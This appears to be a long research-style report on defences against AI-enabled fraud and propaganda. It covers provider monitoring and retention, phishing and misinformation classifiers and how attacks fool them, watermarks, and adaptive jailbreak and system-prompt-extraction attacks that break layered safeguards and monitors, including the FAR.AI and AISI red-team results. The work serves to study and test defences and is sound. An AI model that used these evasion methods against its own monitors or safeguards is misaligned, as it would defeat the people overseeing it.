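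The objection is that this stores everyone's conversations to catch a small number of people. Conversations from banks, law firms and drug companies can include confidential legal advice, financial information that is not yet public, or reports on drug safety, and strict rules often govern who may read such material. Stored conversations can also leak, and a court can order a company to hand them over. Anthropic's promise not to train on business data without permission does not address these concerns.

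Some evidence supports Anthropic's reply. The biology platform mentioned above used a zero-retention service to hide its customers' questions. After Anthropic banned the operator's accounts, researchers on the platform continued to reach Claude through partner companies that kept no data. This case does not show that 30 days is the right retention period, though, and a month of records would cover only part of a long romance scam.

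### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's proposed compromise is the service mentioned earlier that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, announced the service as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, 2026, and opened it to public testing in November, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). The customer can hold the encryption keys and set the access rules, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic.

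This meets much of the privacy objection, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to find staff to deal with the alerts. A large bank already has a security team that can investigate them. A smaller company may not, and alerts give no protection if nobody reads them.

The service is most useful when the customer is a victim. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's access key for Claude and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The new system looks for signs of stolen keys, among other things, and the real owner has a strong reason to act on such a warning.

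Anthropic also lists attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons as targets, but not scams or covert propaganda. Even if it listed them, an advertising agency running fake news sites would receive the alert about its own work.

Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero retention until the new service was ready, which temporarily restored the blind spot that the 30-day rule was meant to remove. For subscribers without a business plan, the June policy still applies to Anthropic's most capable models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic can therefore still search these subscribers' records for misuse across conversations, but they do not get the choice over storage that large companies negotiated.

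## Can these defences recognise deception when the text breaks no obvious rule?

Account records can show that separate requests belong to one fraud, but most of the other defences examine only text. A phishing message may match a bank's real warning about a blocked card word for word. It is harmful because of who sends it, who receives it and whether the card is actually blocked, and none of this can be determined from the wording. Mail providers, banks and recipients know some of these facts, so they can catch deceptions that the company running the language model cannot.

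### Two identical requests

Suppose two people send a chatbot the same request, for a short notice telling a company's staff that payroll has moved to a new system and asking them to check their details by Friday. One trains the staff to recognise phishing and will send the notice as an exercise. The other is a fraudster who will send it to the same staff with a link to a fake login page.

The trainer's request is ordinary. In a study by NIST and Walmart, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. A chatbot that refused every such request would block exercises like this one and also refuse requests from real payroll offices.

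| Defence | Information it uses | Can it tell the two users apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The prompt | No |
| Trained-in rules | The prompt and the conversation so far | Only if the fraudster reveals the purpose |
| Guard model or activation probe | The prompt, the answer and the model's internal numbers | No, because identical text gets identical scores |
| Account monitor | Earlier requests and registration details | Sometimes, for instance if one account has requested notices from ten different employers |
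| Mail filter | The message, its sender and its links | Often, if the address or link doesn't belong to the employer |
| Recipient | Knowledge of the workplace | Yes, by asking the payroll office directly |

A more capable model would not change the answer for the checks that use only text. They have to treat both users alike, and the most they can learn from a text x is how often dishonest people send it:

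P(fraud | x) = F(x) / (F(x) + H(x)),

where F(x) is the number of fraudsters who send that text and H(x) is the number of honest users who do. If two fraudsters and 98 honest people request the payroll notice, even a perfect classifier can only put the chance of fraud at 2%. Refusing the request would stop two fraudsters and turn away 98 honest users.

Both the trainer and the fraudster could add "I run security training here", so the statement would help only if the provider had verified which organisation the account belongs to. That information also comes from outside the text.

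Models can also fail when the intent is plain. *GuardPhish* (2026) tested eight open models with 800 phishing prompts. Several models that recognised phishing intent well when asked to label prompts still often wrote the phishing messages.

### Misinformation classifiers under attack

Social media companies face a similar problem when they use classifiers to find false or manipulative posts. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2024) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that measures how easily an attacker can fool such classifiers. The researchers trained four classifiers on each of its four tasks, ranging in size from BiLSTM, with about a million parameters, to a version of Google's open model Gemma with 7 billion. Eight attack programs then searched for small changes to each text that would reverse its classification.

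BODEGA gives each altered text a score:

score = c × m × s.

Here c is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it does not, while m and s measure, from 0 to 1, how similar the text is to the original in meaning and spelling respectively. A text that changes the verdict with m = 0.7 and s = 0.9 scores 0.63. The table shows the best attack on each task, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Text the classifier reads | Verdicts changed | Average attempts per text | BODEGA score |
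|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news | Whole articles | 90% | 910 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | Single sentences | 84% | 887 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking | A claim with evidence | 83% | 153 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | Twitter threads | 62% | 860 | 0.25 |

Larger models were generally more accurate on unaltered text, but they were not consistently harder to fool. The next table gives the best attack's score when the attacker tried only to make non-credible text pass as credible, as a propagandist would. Higher scores mean a weaker classifier.

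| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly partisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Gemma 7B was much more robust than BERT on partisan news but less robust on the other three tasks. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 27% higher against Gemma than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues have no explanation for this, but suggest that a smaller model may be the better choice where people have a reason to attack it. All four classifiers are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the newest models.

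Some of the successful attacks also changed the meaning of the text. The researchers read 80 of the highest-scoring altered texts, all from one strong attack on BiLSTM, and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning. For rumours, 8 of the 20 texts had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

The partisan news classifier relies on an article's style and cannot check its facts. Even without an attacker, it could therefore pass a calm article that is false and flag an angry one that is true.

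### TREPAT and the limit of 50 attempts

A real platform would probably block someone who submitted 900 versions of the same post. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore limits the attacker to 50 attempts per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. The paper compares its own attack program, TREPAT, which uses a language model to generate rewordings, with BERT-ATTACK, one of the strongest programs in the BODEGA tests. The table shows how many of BERT's classifications each program changed within the limit.

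| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, smaller changes | TREPAT, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 words | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Strongly partisan news | 709 words | 0.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of verdicts on news articles with unlimited attempts, but none under the limit. TREPAT still changed some under the limit, though fewer than 90%. Capping attempts is therefore a useful defence for long texts, but much weaker for short posts, which take fewer attempts to attack. The larger changes to propaganda sentences often altered their meaning, so the 56.3% probably includes some texts that a propagandist could not use.

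TREPAT also received the classifier's exact score after each attempt, an advantage real attackers usually lack. The search is harder when a platform reveals only whether it accepted a post. Przybyła and colleagues point out that an attacker could partly compensate by learning from earlier attacks on the same filter, though this may not work if the operator updates the filter often.

### Phishing defences at the prompt, the message and the recipient

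*SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviews 56 studies of phishing text written by language models and compares 18 defences.

Three of the defences look for malicious intent in the prompt. They can stop a message before the model writes it, but only the company running the model can use them, because nobody else has the prompt.

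Fifteen defences check the finished text, and one of them also reads the prompt. Some look for stylistic habits, such as the lower rate of spelling mistakes in model-written phishing. Others look for social pressure, such as urgency or a claim of authority, or check the sender and links against an organisation's rules.

Only one defence deals with the person who receives the message. It predicts how individual users will react to phishing over time, so that an employer can adapt each user's training.

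The same team tested ten detectors, five from researchers and five from industry, without retraining them. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes all four kinds of result into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of phishing messages caught, and FN is the number missed. TN is the number of honest messages passed, and FP is the number wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

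Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on model-written text than on human-written text. SecureNet, the best on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin, an established open-source mail filter, fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The two collections differ in more than authorship, so authorship may not explain the whole fall. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which filters including Gmail's, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint also became substantially less accurate after a language model reworded the phishing emails.

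A more controlled test used three programs to reword the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet's MCC was 0.74 on one program's versions and 0.46 on another's. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing messages written by a DeepSeek model, while a simpler detector caught 87.8%. But the simpler detector's MCC on that set was only 0.20, so it probably flagged many honest messages as well.

A detector that scores well in its developers' own tests may do worse on other text. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) cites a detector based on the language model T5 that identified 98.96% of model-written phishing emails in its developers' study. When Chen, Wu and colleagues tested a T5 detector on eight sets of reworded or newly generated phishing, its Matthews correlation coefficient ranged from −0.15 to 0.41.

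The detectors did best when a message made an obvious demand. PhishingV3, the best industrial detector, missed some messages that SecureNet caught. Those messages used urgent language less often than the ones both detectors caught, by 23 to 41 percentage points, and less often asked the reader to log in or submit information. A conversational tone made no clear difference.

In human-written email, phishing messages scored higher than honest ones for persuasive techniques such as friendliness and appeals to authority. This difference mostly disappeared in model-written email, because the models made honest messages more persuasive too. Filters that rely on a persuasive style may therefore become less useful as more honest senders use language models.

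### How well people recognise phishing

If a filter misses a message, the recipient has to judge it. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that people fall for roughly 9% to 20% of phishing messages in controlled simulations. The rate can be much higher when the message is written for a particular person. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) describes a test with 101 participants:

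| Type of email | Participants who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written entirely by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The Berlin research institute BIFOLD reports a much larger field experiment with 7,741 participants. Personalised phishing emails written by AI received 2.4 times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about $0.03 each, but messages written by people worked best. The two experiments had different results on whether AI matches human writers, but both suggest that AI makes personalised deception cheap.

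In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), participants found model-written emails more convincing and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection.

Teaching people to look for particular signs may have limited value. In preliminary results from the Walmart study, the type of warning sign in an email made no difference to whether people clicked. People also distrust genuine messages. In a survey by Talker Research for Yubico, which sells security keys, only 30% of respondents identified a real workplace email as genuine.

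AI agents that handle email have to make the same judgement as human recipients. In tests reported in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, some standing instructions led them to fail more than 97% of the time.

### Detectors of machine-written text

If a message looks honest, a detector may still be able to tell that a language model wrote it. Many detectors use the same probabilities as a perplexity filter, but for the opposite purpose. They look for text that a language model finds unusually predictable. Fast-DetectGPT, a well-known example, calculates

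d = (log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where p(x) is the probability that a language model gives the text x, and μ and σ are the average and spread of the log probabilities of alternative wordings. A high d suggests that a machine wrote the text.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this detector on 100 human and 100 machine documents. Machine text scored 4.56 on average, and human text scored −0.24. The detector's AUROC, the chance that a random machine document scored higher than a random human one, was 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

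In the same paper, paraphrasing each document before scoring it, much as Jain and colleagues did with prompts, lowered the AUROC to 0.81 because the paraphrasing program's style hid the style of the original. Paraphrasing changes the wording of a text, which can help against a jailbreak that depends on exact wording but harms an authorship detector.

Attackers can reword text too. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which paraphrasing cut the accuracy of DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Small changes to characters reduced the average MCC of seven detectors from 0.64 to −0.01, which is no better than guessing. But in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Fast-DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.96 on machine text that an attacker had paraphrased.

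The false-positive rate matters more than these averages if a person could lose an account or fail a course because of a flag. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites another test in which only one of four detectors still worked when limited to wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of human texts. Honest writers may also trigger detectors, for instance when a strict template or required length makes their text more uniform.

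A company can detect text written by its own model by storing everything the model writes and searching the collection for a close match, instead of guessing from style. With 15 million stored texts, this method found 80% to 97% of paraphrased machine text at a false-positive rate of 1%. It cannot detect text from other companies' models, or answers the company gives to customers who forbid storage.

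### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer adds while the model writes. In a simple design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours words from one half. A detector with the key counts how many words come from the favoured halves. If G of the T words do, the standard score is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

By chance, about half the words would come from the favoured halves. A text with 130 favoured words out of 200 has a z of 4.2, well above the 2.3 needed for a false-positive rate of 1%. If rewording reduces the count to 112, z falls to 1.7 and the detector misses the text. Shorter texts are also harder to detect. A text message with 26 favoured words out of 40 has the same share as the first example, 65%, but its z is only 1.9.

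*Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested watermark detection on paraphrased texts of 1,500 tokens, far longer than most phishing emails. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the standard score detected 42% of the texts and a new method detected 84%. In *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), detectors found only 6% to 24% of phishing messages with two kinds of watermark after rewriting that largely preserved their meaning.

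Watermarks also cover only models whose developers add them. A fraudster can use another model or write the message by hand.

### Why machine-written does not mean deceptive

A detector that perfectly identified text written by language models would still be poor at detecting fraud. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 emails, ten are phishing. Language models wrote eight of the phishing emails and 300 of the 990 legitimate ones. The detector would flag 308 emails, only 2.6% of them phishing, and would miss the two phishing emails that people wrote.

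People already commonly use AI to write honest messages. An article from the University of Michigan Alumni Association (2026) describes research showing that people rarely question whether AI wrote a personal message, even as the practice spreads. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter or soften a complaint is not deceiving the reader about anything important. The trainer and the fraudster in the payroll example both used a model, so proving that a model wrote the text would not tell them apart.

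Authorship matters more when the sender lies about it. For example, the studio advertised its dating service as fully human while Claude played most of the characters. A reliable watermark would have exposed that lie, whatever the content of the messages.

### Checks that do not depend on wording

Other checks examine the sender, the destination or the truth of the message, so rewording cannot defeat them directly, though they have different gaps.

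| Check | What it can establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Whether a domain's owner authorised the email | The fraudster may own a similar domain or control a real account |
| Link check | Whether a link leads to a known fraud or the wrong organisation | The site may be new, or the message may have no link |
| Payment check | Whether the payee's name matches the account and the payment is unusual | A victim who trusts the scammer may ignore the warning |
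| Provenance record | Who created a file and how it changed | Copied text loses the record, and many honest files have none |
| Fact retrieval | Whether trusted sources support a claim | Private claims do not appear in public sources |

**Sender authentication** relies on three linked standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, lists the servers that may send its email. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. DMARC checks that at least one of these results matches the address the reader sees, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject email that fails. The payroll notice should fail if the fraudster forges the employer's address, but it will pass if the fraudster has taken over an employee's mailbox, because these standards only confirm where an email came from.

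**Links and attachments.** *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails that organisations reported between June 2025 and June 2026. The main request in 73% of them was to follow a link, so link checks apply to most of these emails. But 22.3% asked the reader to do something else, such as phone, reply, open an attachment or send cryptocurrency, sometimes as well as following a link.

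In a second, smaller collection, the share of fake invoices that told people to phone or use another offline contact rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A list of known phone numbers offers little protection, because the ten most common numbers appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that contained a phone number. When the text of an email with a PDF attached made no request, the PDF made one in 96.9% of cases, so a filter that read only the email text would have had little to judge.

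**Payment checks** can work after every text check has failed. A bank can warn a customer that the payee's name does not match the account, or delay an unusually large first payment, without knowing what the scammer wrote. But delays inconvenience honest customers, and they do nothing for someone who has given away a password instead of money.

Provenance records are more useful for photographs and videos than for ordinary messages. A camera or editing program can attach a signed history to a file, which a newspaper can use to show where a picture came from. A missing history does not prove that a file is deceptive, because most genuine files do not have one.

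**Fact retrieval** compares a claim with outside evidence. In the BODEGA tests, BERT and both Gemma models scored an F1 of at least 0.93 on fact-checking, where they received relevant evidence, but no classifier scored above 0.78 on partisan news. Fact-checking also had almost three times as much training data, so the evidence may explain only part of the difference. Relying on evidence gives attackers another target, because the evidence came from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

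A search could reveal that the invented conference in the earlier examples does not exist, unless the fraudster had also built a website for it. A search could not confirm that an employee's payroll details need checking, because only the employer knows that. The employee could find out by calling the employer on a number they already have.

The recipient's mail history can help with such private facts. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) argues that general detectors raise many false alarms because an email that looks odd may be normal for a particular user. Its system searches the user's earlier correspondence before classifying an email. A first message about payroll from an unknown address would then count as more suspicious than the same words from a colleague who sends them every month.

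### What trust-and-safety professionals expected

People who work against online abuse expected generative AI to strengthen both attackers and defenders. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 experts between March 2024 and January 2025, with one six-hour session for each of five fields: scams, election integrity, child safety, hate and harassment, and violent extremism. Most of the researchers work at Google, which hosted the sessions. The results are informed opinion, and the researchers warn against treating them as representative of these fields.

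The experts expected attackers to work faster, need less skill, and operate in languages they do not speak. They said one person could supervise many chatbots running romance scams instead of writing to a few victims by hand. The dating-app studio later worked in much the same way. Some experts also worried about the "liar's dividend", in which a public figure can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist.

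The election experts thought AI might make only a modest difference, since there was already more false content than platforms could moderate. They doubted that companies could fully automate moderation judgements, but hoped that provenance records would help. The scam experts saw AI as a powerful tool for both scammers and those trying to stop them. They wanted to use it to investigate communication networks and the movement of money as well as the wording of messages.

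Several participants hoped that AI could moderate languages for which companies have few human reviewers. Others feared that if AI handled the easy cases cheaply, companies would dismiss the people who understand coded language and local context. One moderator pointed out that easy cases help teams train new staff and agree on their standards.

The experts wanted AI to push organisations to share more information. In a scam, the phone company may know the number, the bank may see the payment, and the AI company may have the draft message. Combining these records could reveal a fraud that looks harmless to each company alone. It would also allow closer monitoring of honest people's messages and finances, and the experts said such uses need careful attention to privacy and other human rights.

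## Why do defences pass their tests and then fail?

Many developers test a defence only on attacks designed before it existed, but real attackers can study the defence before they attack. Circuit breakers, for example, did well in their developers' tests, but an outside researcher then broke them with a stronger attack. Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem repeatedly in the 2010s, and many people who test language models have since made the same mistake.

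### What happened with image classifiers

By 2014, researchers had shown that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Others soon proposed defences, which often did well against the attacks known at the time. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", published in 2018, explained a common reason for such failures. An attack program calculates which change to the image will raise the classifier's error fastest, and many defences only disrupted that calculation. Changes that could fool the classifier still existed, and attackers could find them by adapting the program.

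Researchers concluded that a convincing test needs an attack designed for the particular defence. This was fairly easy with images, because simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent found adversarial examples far better than any person could. A tester only had to adapt some code and run it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences for language models are tested less well than image classifiers were a decade earlier. Attack programs that worked well on images are slow and unreliable on text. GCG, for instance, tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to tune a string of about 20 tokens. Many researchers therefore reuse a fixed list of jailbreaks that worked on older models. Others run a general attack program for a short time without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most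 of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to find out how little would be enough. Their result is strong evidence against a claim that a defence is secure, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary scammers the defence would stop.

### What a sound test needs

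The attacker in a test has to know how the defence works and adapt to it. Developers are often best placed to find the weak points of their own defence, and Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend some time attacking it by hand. Outside testers need unusual access to do this well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let the testers use unreleased prototypes, read the written reasoning of its monitoring models and switch off individual protections.

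A success rate also means little unless the tester states how many attempts the attacker had. A defence that stops 99.5% of single attempts has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of 1,000 independent attempts, and attackers who learn from their failures will do better still. OpenAI now publishes some of its jailbreak results for a range of attempt limits, so readers can see how quickly protection falls as attempts increase.

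Human testers are still necessary because, with text, they often find attacks that programs miss, which is not the case with images. On a selected part of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers as a group succeeded every time. The group had more than 500 members, so a single attacker would probably succeed less often.

The tester should set the false-positive rate before the attack begins. Otherwise a developer can stop almost any attack by lowering the decision threshold, which also flags more harmless texts from honest users. Many of the attacks that got past detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like ordinary office notes, so the detectors could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless texts.

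Finally, evaluators have to judge how useful the model's answer is to the attacker. AISI counts a jailbreak as successful if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This excludes cases where the model complies but gives a vague or wrong answer. The criterion works less well for deception, since almost any model can write a usable scam message. A better measure would be how much time the model saves the scammer, or how many more people the message fools. In early 2026, AISI published a method for measuring how much text models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

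Even a test that meets all these conditions can only fail to break the defence. It can't prove that nobody else will.

### Nine configurations and a persistent attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

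Deep and colleagues gave a chatbot three secrets, including an access token, in the standing instructions that users don't see. An attacking program then tried to extract them over up to 500 rounds, sending ten prompts per round and rewriting the most successful ones for the next. Both the chatbot and the attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off. An answer's leak score rose by 0.30 for each secret it contained, and by smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and for phrases copied from the instructions. The researchers counted a defence as broken when an answer scored at least 0.9 out of 1.

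| Defence | Approximate attempts before it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Filters on the user's prompt | 390 |
| Instructions never to reveal the secrets | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 840 |
| Instructions that rank the operator's rules above the user's | 2,470 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 2,770 |
| All of the above defences together | Not broken in 5,000 |
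| Check of the output in ordinary program code | Not broken |
| All of the above defences plus the output check | Not broken |

Against each defence that broke, the attacker made almost no progress for many rounds and then obtained nearly everything in a single round. After 250 attempts on the chatbot with security rules at both ends, the worst leak was a fragment of its instructions, with a score of 0.05. By attempt 2,770, the score had reached 0.95. A developer who stopped testing after 250 attempts would have thought the defence almost perfect.

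The output check compared each answer with the standing instructions and blocked any answer that repeated part of them. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attempts with this check, used alone or with the other defences, though they also describe six runs of 5,000 attempts, which would total 30,000. Because the check is a program that searches for a fixed string, an attacker can't word a prompt to make it ignore its rule, as they can with a language model.

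This was an easy case, because the operator knew exactly which strings to look for. The program that scored the leaks also looked for exact matches, so if the chatbot had reworded its instructions or encoded a secret, the answer could have passed the check and still counted as no leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The zero therefore means that the attacker never obtained the protected text word for word.

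A developer can't stop false payroll notices by searching for a particular string, because a real notice can contain the same words. Some frauds include a known string, such as the address of a phishing site, which ordinary code can block reliably. But the scammer can leave the address out of the request and paste it in afterwards.

### Do layers add up?

Developers often answer results like these by combining defences. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past all three is

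P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did).

The result depends on how often the later layers miss the attacks that have already got past the earlier ones:

| Share that each later layer misses of what reaches it | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|
| 10%, as with independent errors | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100%, because all three fail on the same attacks | 10% |

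Real layers of defence can fail together because they often process the same text, and developers may train them on the same examples or write them around the same policy.

The evidence on how closely the errors of different layers match is mixed. In one case, one layer stopped requests that another almost always let through. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, in which testers asked for help with evading biological screening. An early variant rarely refused when the separate classifiers were turned off, but the variants with full production safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. These results are good evidence that the layers did not share a weakness, but the test used a fixed set of requests rather than an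 attacker who adapted to the refusals.

Deep and colleagues' results also support layering defences. Each of the five prompt filters and instructions broke within 2,770 attempts when used alone. Used together, without the output check, they let something leak in only 23 of 5,000 attempts, and the worst leak scored 0.10, too low to include a secret. Combining the scores of Anthropic's probe and larger classifier also helped, because the two made different mistakes.

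Nasr and colleagues used stronger attacks and bypassed every detector they tested. They also found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

Layered defences can also fail sooner against an attacker who adapts after each refusal. If three independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, a random attempt gets past all three once in 1,000 tries on average. But if the system reveals which layer stopped each attempt, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. That might take about ten tries per layer, or 30 in total, provided the methods that beat each layer still work when combined. Operators can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer acted, or by running some checks in the background, as Anthropic does with self-assessment.

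None of these tests used deceptive text, on which different checks are probably much more likely to fail together. The invitation to a non-existent conference would pass every check that reads only the text, so adding another check of that kind would hardly help. Checks on the account, the sender or the payee use other information, so they are more likely to catch what the text checks miss.

### Models that anyone can download

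Layers around a model protect it only while the developer controls how people use it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the guard model and the account monitor, and train away the refusals for little money. The developer also can't repair a weakness in copies people already have. Davies, who leads AISI's team of test attackers, estimates in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

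In July 2026, AISI reported that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A scammer can write a convincing message with a model far weaker than the best, so the gap probably protects people even less against deception than against hacking.

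A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins in October 2026. The models lost the dangerous ability and little else, but further training may restore it. The approach would be hard to apply to deception, because a model learns to write both real and false invitations from the same letters, notices and advertisements.

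### Switching to another provider

If one company's model refuses a request, the user can also try another company's model. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four closed models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built attacks from 67 known techniques and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area. The areas were hacking and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons.

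| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 combinations guided by experts | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that worked from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, which is further evidence that human testers are valuable. The experts mostly exploited weak areas that random search had already exposed.

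Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which makes their test weak by the standard that Nasr and colleagues set. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore do not establish that those models are secure. The failures of the other two models are more informative, because the attacks were simple and many of the techniques came from public sources. Newer versions are not always safer. Grok 4.5 eliminated the biological jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but had at least as many jailbreaks in the other areas.

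An attacker who can use any of the four models pays only the lowest price in the table, however much the other companies spend on protection. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that other developers already defend against. Better engineering could therefore narrow the gap between the models, but one company cannot do that work for its competitors. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet a minimum standard.

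The tests did not cover fraud or propaganda. Timm and colleagues argue that developers have put most effort into guarding against biological weapons and hacking, so a model that is weak in those areas is probably weak elsewhere too.

### Weaker coverage of some languages

AISI warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that a smaller monitoring model does not. The attacker can then communicate with the model in a form the monitor can't interpret. Hong and colleagues also list languages with little training data among the blind spots that attackers exploit.

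A better classifier could close part of this gap, but only with examples of harmful and harmless text in each language and people who can check the results. An average false-positive rate may also hide much higher rates for speakers of less common languages. Self-assessment has an advantage here because the model that wrote the conversation can read it, although it may have had less safety training in that language.

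This matters for deception because a language model lets scammers write to people whose language they don't speak. This help may therefore make the most difference where moderation is weakest.

### How long safeguards withstand experts

AISI measures safeguards by the time its experts need to break them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, but some systems had become much slower to break. For one leading model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that allowed biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

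The improvement was uneven. Davies gives five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have built extra monitors for biology, where there are fewer innocent uses to disrupt. Deceptive writing has many innocent uses, so protection against its misuse is probably closer to the ten-minute end, though AISI has not given a separate time for it.

More recent figures also suggest progress on hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the then-newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The tests had different targets and goals, so the six hours and the earlier seven don't show a trend.

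AISI attributes the differences in models' resistance to attack mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. It found that models' scores on hard science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so greater capability does not seem to explain the gains.

Expert hours may also become a less reliable measure as attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a tool exists, the next attack may take much less human time.

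### Is a higher cost for attackers a success?

AISI argues that safeguards are worth the money even if experts eventually break every system. Strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. During this delay, which some researchers call an "adaptation buffer", defenders can use the same ability to protect themselves, and governments can prepare.

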